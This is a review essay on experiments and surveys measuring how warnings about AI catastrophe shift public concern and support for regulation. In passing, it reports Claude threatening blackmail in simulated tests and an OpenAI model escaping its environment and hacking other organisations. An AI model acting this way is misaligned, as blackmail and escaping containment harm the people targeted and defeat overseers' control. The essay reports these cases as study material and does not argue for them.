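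Such adjustments can't remove self-selection entirely, since two people of the same age and party may differ in how much they already care about the climate. The effect on the country was also very small, because only about one adult in ten had seen the film at the cinema. If the film had raised the share of worried people among its viewers by ten percentage points, the national figure would have risen by one point. Leiserowitz asked people how they intended to vote and didn't study how they voted, so the survey can't confirm the LessWrong post's claim that the film changed voting patterns.

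Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed British cinema-goers before and after the same film. Viewers became more concerned about climate change, and many said they were strongly motivated to act. But they became less likely to believe that climate change would cause extreme events like those in the film, and they had trouble telling the science from the fiction. Many didn't know what they could usefully do. In discussion groups a month later, much of the extra concern seemed to have worn off. A German team led by Fritz Reusswig also questioned cinema audiences before and after the film and found little sign that it had made people fatalistic.

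In the British study, viewers thought more about how bad climate change could be, but the film's exaggerated plot made the worst effects seem less likely. An AI film could have the same effect if its plot reminded people of *The Terminator*. The LessWrong post acknowledges this risk and recommends a slow, realistic story that starts with the flawed chatbots of 2025 and shows the catastrophe only in the last few minutes.

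*An Inconvenient Truth* is closer to a fear appeal than either of the disaster films, because it ends with a list of things viewers can do. Jessica Nolan found that people who watched it knew more about global warming, were more concerned, and were more willing to reduce their own emissions. But in her second study, that willingness didn't necessarily lead to action a month later.

Grant Jacobsen studied what people bought rather than what they said. In the two months after the film's release, purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments for cutting emissions elsewhere, rose by about 50 per cent in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it, compared with other areas. The two kinds of area had followed similar trends at other times, so this is fairly good evidence that the film led some people to buy offsets. He found little sign that the effect lasted. Buying an offset is also easy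 and private, so the result doesn't show that viewers would have written to Congress or accepted a carbon tax.

### Nuclear war within living memory

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the success of *The Day After* to memories of the Second World War and familiar pictures of Hiroshima. Viewers of a film about an AI takeover would have no such memories.

The claim that *The Day After* affected public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons goes further than the studies support. Part of the evidence offered for it is Schofield and Pavelchak's survey, which found changes in attention, emotion and intentions. Other surveys found that policy views did not change. If living memory helped the film at all, it helped to upset people and hold their attention for a few weeks.

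Memory of the war also does not explain the film's effects well. Most of the audience lived in a country whose mainland cities had not been bombed, and about half of all Americans in 1983 had been born after the war. If memory gave the film its power, older viewers should have reacted most strongly, but according to Fiske, the young and the politically inexperienced were especially likely to report learning a lot from it.

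Nuclear war was also less concrete to most Americans than Trippenbach and colleagues assume. When Fiske and two colleagues asked people what nuclear war brought to mind, they gave about twice as many abstract images, such as total destruction, as concrete ones, such as burning buildings. Hiroshima survivors described human suffering instead. Most Americans seem to have known about the bombings without being able to picture one, and the film gave them some of the missing detail. A good film could presumably help people picture an AI catastrophe in the same way.

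Trippenbach and colleagues' argument is stronger if it is about belief rather than memory. In 1983 people already knew that nuclear weapons existed and could destroy a city. In local surveys that year, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. *The Day After* only had to show what such a war would be like. A film about AI would also have to persuade viewers that the danger was real, and the British study of *The Day After Tomorrow* suggests that a spectacular disaster can leave viewers less convinced.

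According to Fiske, policy views did not change because opinions about nuclear weapons came from lifelong values, group loyalties and major historical events. Few people have held opinions about AI for that long, so an AI film might influence them more. Whoever first explained the film to the public could also influence those opinions, as Shultz tried to do in the interview after *The Day After*.

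## Experiments in which people read warnings about AI

A single warning seems able to shift people's opinions about AI a little. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have shown people articles, videos or headlines about the dangers of AI and asked for their opinions immediately afterwards. People usually viewed AI more negatively after seeing the warnings. It is less clear whether they also wanted new laws, because only one of the experiments with a comparison group that saw no warning reports results on this.

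### News items about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, ran the earliest of these studies in December 2022. Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, recruited 500 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each of ten groups of 50 read one article or watched one video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race. The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 per cent beforehand to 20.3 per cent afterwards.

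Georgiadis also asked people to list three events that could cause extinction. Depending on the item, between 26 and 64 per cent added AI to their list or moved it up after the warning. These shares probably exaggerate the effect. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction are likely to list AI even if they are no more worried than before. The study also counted every move up as a success and every move down as no effect. If people had answered the question twice without seeing a warning, a few would still have moved AI up by chance.

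In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items, each on 50 Americans.

| Item | Rise in stated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| *The Economist* | About 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | About 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | About 4 | 0.9 |
| *Time*, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | About 4 | 1.3 |

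The Observatory thinks the more trusted outlets did better. More than 80 per cent of people had some trust in *Time*, CNN, CNBC and *The Economist*, compared with about 58 per cent for Fox News. But one *Time* article had the largest effect on the stated chance of extinction and the other had one of the smallest, which trust in the magazine can't explain. The groups were also too small to support a ranking. After the CNN item, 48 per cent of people moved AI up their list of threats, compared with about 30 per cent after the Fox items. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 19 points, slightly more than the gap itself.

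The main weakness of both rounds is that everyone saw a warning, so there was no unwarned group for comparison. Outside events can't explain much of the change, because people answered both sets of questions in the same online form. But some people may have raised their estimates to please the researchers.

Georgiadis found wide support for a government role in regulating AI among people whose awareness had risen, but they may have felt the same before they saw the warning. Support for military involvement in AI development did not rise, so there is no sign that these warnings made people want their own country to build superintelligence first.

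*Effective AI Outreach*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes a pilot study with an even weaker design. Participants spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 80 per cent then said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. People are poor judges of how much they have just changed their minds, and asking them whether a text has changed their minds encourages them to say yes.

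### An audience at Harvard

No one argued against the Observatory's items, but Nate Soares of MIRI faced opposition when he presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues. One objection was that language models may be easier to align with human values than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

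*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and the other eight did not change theirs.

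So the warning still moved newcomers when someone argued against it, and may have moved experts slightly the other way, though two people are very little evidence. The audience was far from typical. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before Soares spoke, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 96 per cent afterwards. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they would include anyone who found the talk absurd and left early.

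### A one-page article and support for regulation

In May 2024, Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen ran the clearest test of policy support. Their sample of about 3,000 Americans matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, another read one of similar length on its risks, and the control group read no article. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

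People who read about the risks rated the importance of federal AI regulation 0.21 points higher than the control group did. The p-value of 0.008 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.37, and together with the group sizes it implies a standardised effect of about 0.12. That is less than half the average for fear appeals in the trials that Bigsby and Albarracín combined, but twice the 0.06 for messages about the environment and society. The article on benefits did not reduce support for regulation.

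The article on risks turned people against AI much more than it increased their support for regulation. It lowered their expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, and their support for developing AI further by 0.67 points. The 0.67 figure needs checking, because the published text reports the same effects (−0.67 for the article on risks and +0.24 for the one on benefits) and the same p-values for a different question, about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. One of the pairs may be a copying error.

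Readers of the article on risks also agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI applications, but their trust in science fell by 0.22 points. Trust was measured by asking readers whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones, so the result reflects optimism about science more than confidence in scientists. A drop in confidence in scientists would matter to campaigners, though, because a regulator would have to rely on scientists to test AI systems.

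These results may not fully apply to catastrophe narratives, because the article warning about AI covered the same everyday subjects as the article on benefits. It warned that students might no longer learn to write, AI systems might make serious errors, and surveillance might spread. The closest it came to catastrophe, in the researchers' account, was harm done by "unfeeling robots". The best evidence that a warning about AI raises support for regulation therefore comes from an article closer to what Trippenbach and colleagues recommend than to MIRI's message. Bingaman and colleagues did test a single sentence that mentioned the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was only about three percentage points lower among people who read it than among those who did not.

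The comparison with the control group also has a flaw. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with their article, but the control group had no article to skip. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group and 877 in the group that read about risks. The researchers may have planned unequal groups, but if they removed many people for skipping the article, those who remained were more patient or more interested in AI than the control group. They would also have removed people who quickly clicked past the article because it frightened them, which is the reaction that critics of catastrophe narratives worry about.

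### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics worry that warnings about extinction draw concern away from the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. If this distraction hypothesis is correct, a catastrophe narrative could make people more afraid of AI but weaken their support for laws against these harms.

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made a related complaint in 2016, and many more people did after the two open letters of spring 2023. That June, *Nature* argued in an editorial that people should stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that talk of the end of humanity diverts attention from real harms and suits technology companies. Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell have also criticised the existential risk narrative in the popular media, as Swoboda and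 colleagues note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025).

AlgorithmWatch, which studies how automated systems affect society, holds a milder view. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take long-term risks seriously, but that extreme positions, whether hopeful or fearful, rest on weak analysis and hinder effective governance. Accepting this argument does not require believing that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide between present and future harms.

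Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the public has a fixed amount of concern. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. People in the warned groups read five headlines, each with a short introduction. The researchers took these from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in content but not in writing quality.

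The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" various harms. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up a harm's likelihood with its impact, so they added separate questions about each in the second experiment and asked all three questions in the third. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who read about extinction should give immediate harms lower ratings than the control group.

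| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p = 0.00) | Not reported | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

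The p-values in the table are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses. Only one result is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and it goes against the hypothesis, because people in the first experiment who read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, about a twentieth of the scale, which narrowly misses significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment. The 95 per cent confidence interval there, calculated from the unadjusted p-value, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any real reduction among those respondents was probably very small.

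The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats this as a refutation of the hypothesis. Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

Her caution is justified, because the experiments test only part of what the critics claim. A survey respondent can rate both misinformation and extinction 8 out of 10, but a senator with limited time for AI, or a foundation with one grant to award, has to choose. Hanna and Bender's complaint about technology companies is about this competition for limited time and money, so a survey of the public can't settle it. Requiring people to rank the harms would come closer to a test. Hoes and Gilardi included such a question, but their article gives no figures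 from it.

The article reports the largest set of experiments on extinction warnings, but it also leaves out the results for policy support and petition signing, which matter most to campaigners. The researchers put their data in a public archive, so someone could still work out whether headlines about extinction led to more signatures than headlines about bias.

After reading the headlines, people became slightly more inclined to think AI capable of catastrophe. This is evidence against one strong claim about avoidance, the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that most people are unable to engage with a message about human extinction. If that were so, the headlines should have had no effect or made people dismiss the danger. However, the headlines were short, and the website paid people to read them.

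### Less confidence in safety testing

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people a much longer warning. They mainly tested whether people see AI differently when a writer describes it in human terms, for instance as "thinking", and found little sign of this. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they also gave 100 Americans seven or eight pages about the dangers of AI, which they called the Doomsday packet.

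The reading about AI risks contained extracts from three real publications. The first was an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The second was a *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, leaving Google to warn about it. The third was an account by the AI company Anthropic of simulated tests in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Participants had no training in computer science. They took a short test after each extract, and 97 of them passed. Most of the other participants in the study read neutral explanations of language models or of the recommendation systems used by shops and streaming services.

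The warned group's view of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, where higher is more positive. Their belief that testing can prevent AI from causing harm fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Both ratings rose slightly among people who read neutral explanations of language models. Compared with the neutral explanations, the warning lowered each rating by about half a point.

The comparison with neutral readers also changes the result on loss of control. Hou and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with statements about this risk, for example that humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI systems. Agreement fell from 3.21 to 3.07 in the warned group, by about 0.35 points among people who read neutral texts about language models, and by about 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. The second survey used different statements from the first,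 and these were probably harder to accept, so the fall in the warned group does not show that the warning reassured people. "Humans may become overly reliant on AI systems", for instance, is a milder claim than that no one will be able to switch them off. Compared with either neutral group, the warned readers ended up more worried about losing control. Hou and colleagues did not test this difference. They looked only at the change within the warned group, which they judged inconclusive.

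The warning lowered people's confidence in safety testing, one of the most common proposals for regulating AI. This matters because, under the EPPM, a warning leads people to act only if they believe a remedy would work. Anthropic's account of blackmail may have contributed, since it describes AI systems from several companies misbehaving in similar ways. A reader who loses faith in testing could give up on regulation, as the EPPM would predict, or decide that only a ban would be enough. The researchers did not ask about support for any policy, so their results can't show which happened.

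The warning also did little to change whom people held responsible. Before and after reading it, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for various accidents. Hou and colleagues found moderate evidence that the ranking of developers did not change. Framing theory suggests that people find a law more appropriate when they blame a company, but this warning frightened people about AI without making them blame the companies more.

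### The effects side by side

The studies used different scales, so the last column below gives each effect as a share of the scale's full range.

| Study | Warning | Compared with | Outcome | Effect | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgiadis | One article or video | Same people beforehand | Chance of extinction from AI | +6.8 points out of 100 | 7% |
| Kestin and Soares | Public event of about an hour | Same people beforehand | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | +6 points out of 100 | 6% |
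| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | People who saw none | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | +0.25 to +0.28 (1 to 5) | 6 to 7% |
| Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen | Article of about 400 words | People who read a definition | Importance of federal regulation | +0.21 (1 to 7) | 3.5% |
| Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen | Article of about 400 words | People who read a definition | Support for developing AI | −0.67 (1 to 7) | 11% |
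| Hou and colleagues | Seven or eight pages | People who read neutral texts | View of AI's effect on society | −0.53 (five-point scale) | 13% |
| Hou and colleagues | Seven or eight pages | People who read neutral texts | Belief in safety testing | −0.54 (five-point scale) | 14% |

The table includes only one effect on policy support, and it is the smallest effect listed. People may change their minds about a law less readily than about a technology, or support for regulation may already have been too high to rise much. The length of the warning could explain the larger effects in the last two rows, but so could the test that its readers had to pass on its contents.

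On average, people who read that AI is dangerous became more worried about it, and in the one experiment that reports policy support, they became slightly more supportive of regulation. These averages could still hide a minority who reacted against the warning, like the doubters in the 63-country climate trial.

### One warning, one sitting

All these studies surveyed people only on the day they saw the warning, so none measured whether the effects lasted. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. The effect of a few headlines may fade even faster than that of *The Day After Tomorrow* did among British cinema-goers. The effects could also build up, since people who follow the news may read dozens of warnings a year.

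People who follow the news also read that the warnings are exaggerated. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen recommend testing arguments for and against AI on the same readers, and suggest that trust in whoever delivers a message may change its effect. Zhang's *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) could help with the question of trust. In April 2026 she randomly varied whether 635 Chinese adults received information about AI from scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system. She asked about their fear of AI and their trust in AI and in science.

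The results are also ageing. Most participants answered between December 2022 and June 2024, and a warning that was new to many readers in 2023 may be familiar now. Public awareness changed quickly even within that period. Before seeing any warning, about 7 per cent of the Observatory's participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction in December 2022, and about 12 per cent of a new group did so in April 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. Only the first round included Dutch people, which could explain some of the rise.

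Few of the experiments measured what people did, although this is not hard to do. Researchers who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and jobs recorded whether respondents signed real petitions on Change.org. Researchers testing extinction warnings could do the same and follow up with participants a month later.

The reported results include almost no measures of fear or efficacy, the EPPM's two main variables. When the Observatory published its first study online, one reader objected that success should not mean giving people "a new nightmare". Someone replied in the study's defence that nobody seemed very stressed by the information, but the survey had no question about stress. Without measures of fear and efficacy, a small average effect could mean that most readers felt mildly concerned, or that some felt alarmed and others stopped thinking about it.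 Experiments that compare different warnings, like the one with 1,200 Americans described in *Is Fear Productive When Communicating AI X-Risk?*, are better able to distinguish these possibilities.

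## Experiments that vary the tone, the remedy or the theme

The experiment with 1,200 Americans comes closest to testing whether a warning about AI needs to include a remedy. Johanna Roniger ran it for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford and summarised it in the forum post *Is Fear Productive When Communicating AI X-Risk?* ("x-risk" means existential risk). She compared a frightening article with two that described the same danger more hopefully, and all three with a control group.

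### Fear, hope and a mixture

All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fear article described only these risks. The hope article was a hope appeal, meaning that it also described the risks but stressed promising efforts to reduce them. The mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope. Roniger randomly assigned each participant to one of the articles or to the control group.

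Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised these ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among those who read the fear article, 9 per cent chose 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and the share who chose 1 was a third of the control group's. Estimates of how likely an existential catastrophe was within five and ten years followed the same pattern.

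Roniger then asked whether people would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Readers of all three articles were significantly more supportive than the control group. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. An automatic summary under the forum post overstates this result by saying that the hopeful appeal created greater support for regulation.

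The results were different for a six-month pause in some AI development, where the fear article increased support the most. Participants read a short overview of differing opinions about the pause before answering. People who felt more afraid were more supportive, while people who felt more hopeful were less so. Women and older people were also more likely to support it.

Participants said how likely they were to look for more information about the risks, or to start a conversation about them, in the next six months. These intentions were slightly but significantly stronger in the groups that read the fear article or the hope article than in the control group. Fear and hope were both associated with stronger intentions.

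### How the EPPM fared

The fear article described a grave threat and offered no way to avert it, so the EPPM predicts that many of its readers would go into fear control.

| Outcome | What fear control would look like | Result for the fear article |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Some readers deny the danger | Largest rise of the three articles, and far fewer ratings of "extremely low" |
| Credibility of the article | Readers dismiss it as exaggerated | Less credible than the more hopeful articles |
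| Support for a federal regulator | Lower than after the hope article, perhaps lower than in the control group | Higher than in the control group, and not significantly different from the hope article |
| Support for a pause | The same | Largest rise of the three articles |
| Intention to read and talk about the risk | Readers avoid the subject | Slightly higher than in the control group |

Only the credibility result fits, and even that has a simpler explanation. Readers may distrust any article that mentions only one side, whether or not it frightens them.

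The fear article increased support for two policies, even though it offered no remedy. This counts against both Rogers's theory and the EPPM, and most of all against the idea that most people cannot engage with a message about extinction.

A defender of the EPPM could reasonably reply that the survey questions supplied the missing remedy, especially since the comparison with the FDA gave people a reason to think a regulator would work. But this reply limits how much the model can predict about real warnings. If one mention of a familiar agency is enough to prevent fear control, people who read a frightening article and later hear about a bill in the news should be in much the same position as Roniger's participants.

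The mixed article is a bigger problem for the EPPM. It described a serious threat and then reported encouraging news about efforts to reduce it, which is roughly what the model recommends, but it was not the most effective article on any outcome. The hopeful ending may have calmed people before it persuaded them of anything. Consistent with this, the mixed article raised perceived risk less than the fear article did.

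The EPPM does better on the reasons for the results. Roniger used mediation analysis, which divides an article's effect into the parts that go through different feelings and beliefs. Each part is a product:

effect through a belief = effect of the article on the belief × effect of the belief on support

Roniger found that the hope article's advantage on regulation came at least partly from readers thinking that regulation would be more effective (higher response efficacy) and that the article was more credible. The advantage did not come from hope replacing fear, because more frightened people supported regulation more. Fear and confidence in the remedy both seem to have increased support for the regulator.

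As in Feldman and Hart's experiment, this part of the evidence is weaker than the comparison between articles, because already wanting a regulator may lead someone to say that it would work.

Hope seems to have weakened support for the pause for a different reason. If researchers are making good progress on the risks, there is less need to stop. In Hornsey and Fielding's experiment, news that carbon emissions had levelled off similarly made people less motivated. A regulator is still useful while that progress continues. So campaigns for a pause and for a regulator may need different tones, even if they describe the same danger to the same people.

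### One article for each tone

Roniger used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles, such as clearer writing or a more persuasive example, could have caused the results. A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out this flaw, which is the main one in the design. Comparing each article with the control group avoids part of the problem. It shows that this particular fear article increased support for a pause, although another might not have.

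The experiment also changed threat and efficacy together, because the hope article contained more about efforts to reduce the risk and also frightened people less. If it had increased support for a regulator by much more than the fear article, researchers could not have told whether the remedy or the calmer tone was responsible. The experiment had no mild article without a remedy, which researchers would need to test whether the effect of threat depends on efficacy.

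The groups may have been too small to reveal a difference between the articles. If they were equal in size, each had about 300 people. A useful rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

With 300 people per group, the smallest difference a study can reliably detect is about 0.23 standard deviations. In the health trials that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined, messages with a statement about efficacy beat messages without one by 0.22. So Roniger could easily have missed a gap between hope and fear of the size that health research suggests.

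Roniger also acknowledges that she had only one summer for the work, tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and found it hard to choose among statistical methods. She shared the dissertation online without formally publishing it, and asked readers to treat the results with some caution. Her safest finding is probably that readers of all three articles supported regulation more than the control group did, because it appeared three times and Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen found the same with a different article. The differences between tones need to be tested in another experiment.

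### Ranking jobs, children and extinction

The main evidence for replacing warnings about extinction with warnings about everyday harms is a message ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

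The survey used best-worst scaling, also called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff. In each question, a respondent sees a few messages and picks the most and least compelling. Suppose Priya sees messages about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Her two choices reveal her preference in five of the six possible pairs, all except children and inequality. Each respondent answered 15 questions with four randomly chosen messages in each, and so saw each message about three times on average.

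The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

Suppose ten people see the same four messages as Priya.

| Message (invented results) | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 4 | 1 | +0.3 |
| Inequality | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 0 | 5 | −0.5 |

This method has an advantage over asking people to rate each message, because many people rate everything highly, and choosing among messages forces them to discriminate. But the scores always add up to zero, so some messages must get positive scores and others negative ones, whether all of the messages are persuasive or none is.

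In the actual survey, messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last.

A low score does not show that extinction messages fail to persuade people, let alone that they put people off. If the jobs message raised support for an AI law by 0.6 points on a 7-point scale and the extinction message raised it by 0.2, people might rank jobs first and extinction last. They might give the same ranking if the jobs message had no effect and the extinction message lowered support by 0.4. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a control group that reads no message, which a ranking doesn't have. Hoes and Gilardi, who had a control group, found that headlines about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe.

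The ranking also depends on people's ability to predict what would make them act. They may not predict this well for jobs, the winning theme. Trippenbach and colleagues report that focus group participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A single message can also change a theme's average a lot. One of the three mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did very badly, and without it the theme would have averaged about zero. Other messages about extinction might have done better or worse than the three in the survey.

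According to the abstract of their paper, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group. In the results section, however, it came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The results for messages about weapons of mass destruction fit poorly with the claim that people reject extinction messages because they avoid thinking about death. These weapons kill people too, but messages about them ranked above those about inequality. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security raised the weapons messages' scores. If so, people can respond to a deadly threat when they find it credible and current, which supports the explanation based on distance more than the one based on fear of death. The researchers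 acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of how terror management theory applies to warnings about AI.

Trippenbach and his three co-authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, all of which run or advise campaigns. They know which messages campaigners can use, but they also have a professional interest in a finding that favours a new communication strategy. This interest is a reason to want an independent replication, but not to dismiss the ranking.

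Even if Trippenbach and colleagues are right about what motivates people, someone who signs a petition about children and chatbots has not endorsed a halt to superintelligence. They hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could later help with catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign might produce only age limits on chatbots.

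### A British trial with a real petition

The director of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, requested funding in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* to test eight versions of a message in Britain and the United States. A LessWrong post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports a March 2026 trial in which the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On an index of up to 100, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

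Extinction also came last in the British trial, which had a stronger design than the American ranking. But jobs did less well in the trial than in the ranking, and the most mobilising subject, the environment, was not among the six themes in the American survey. Campaigners who replace extinction with jobs because of the American ranking may be choosing the wrong everyday harm, at least in Britain.

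A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the index to the most successful theme. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is better evidence than stated willingness. But that total includes people who read about very different harms, so we can't tell from it how many signed because of extinction.

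Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, while in Roniger's experiment fear predicted support for a pause. These findings are compatible because approving of a policy and acting on it are different outcomes. Angry people usually have someone to blame, so a warning that names the companies taking the risk might lead to more action than one that describes extinction as an accident. However, the trial measured anger without manipulating it, and politically active people may have been both angrier and readier to sign.

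These results come from a supporter's post, which is not always reliable about other research. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people have no personal experience of an AI takeover, but the post credits them with the argument that extinction leaves no hero or survivor to care about.

### Company heads or a real incident

Who gives a warning may matter as much as its tone. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show which parts of a message they like.

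The message began with familiar problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then covered future catastrophes and ended with six measures, including government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". In July it included warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence that catastrophe was plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

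For August, Engagious replaced the company heads with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed environment and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most people in the groups had not heard of this, and many were horrified. The firm said a danger that had sounded speculative in July now seemed real. Engagious also added an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction, and people responded by naming films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

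This suggests that a real incident can make an extinction warning more credible. Low credibility was the fear article's weakness in Roniger's experiment. The evidence is thin because the two rounds had different participants, who were not randomly assigned, and the firm changed other parts of the message at the same time. For instance, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better.

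People in the July groups supported the six measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If this is also true of the wider public, a campaign can win support for testing and incident reports without first persuading people that extinction is likely. The six measures did not include a halt to superintelligence, which is much harder to justify without that belief.

The groups also doubted the remedies for different reasons. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation." Some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits the United States set for itself, and most of those men wanted a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. To raise response efficacy, a campaign would probably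 have to answer these objections separately rather than tell everyone that "regulation works."

### Making a distant danger feel close

A story can make an unfamiliar danger seem more real. The pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach* gave each of 25 people one of four texts: a summary of experts' concerns, an explanation of how an AI system might pursue its goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Readers of the story reported the largest increases in concern and in support for regulation. But the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance, and a fifth of the participants were the researcher's friends and relatives. People also spent more than twice as long on the survey with the story as on the one with the summary of experts' concerns.

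In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their system for helping people write stories about themselves. It asks a person about her life, uses the answers to begin a story about the effects of a policy problem, and suggests short continuations as she writes the rest. The stories concerned either science funding (1,007 people) or the security of satellites against cyberattack (894 people). Neither is AI risk, but an attack on satellites is similarly unfamiliar, technical and easy to think of as someone else's problem.

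In each experiment, one group used the system to write about the policy problem. Another read an expert's story on the same subject, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Effect of writing a personal story | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the problem feels | +0.36 | +0.80 |
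| Science funding: policy attitudes | +0.16 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security: how close the problem feels | +0.38 | +0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy attitudes | +0.54 | +0.67 |

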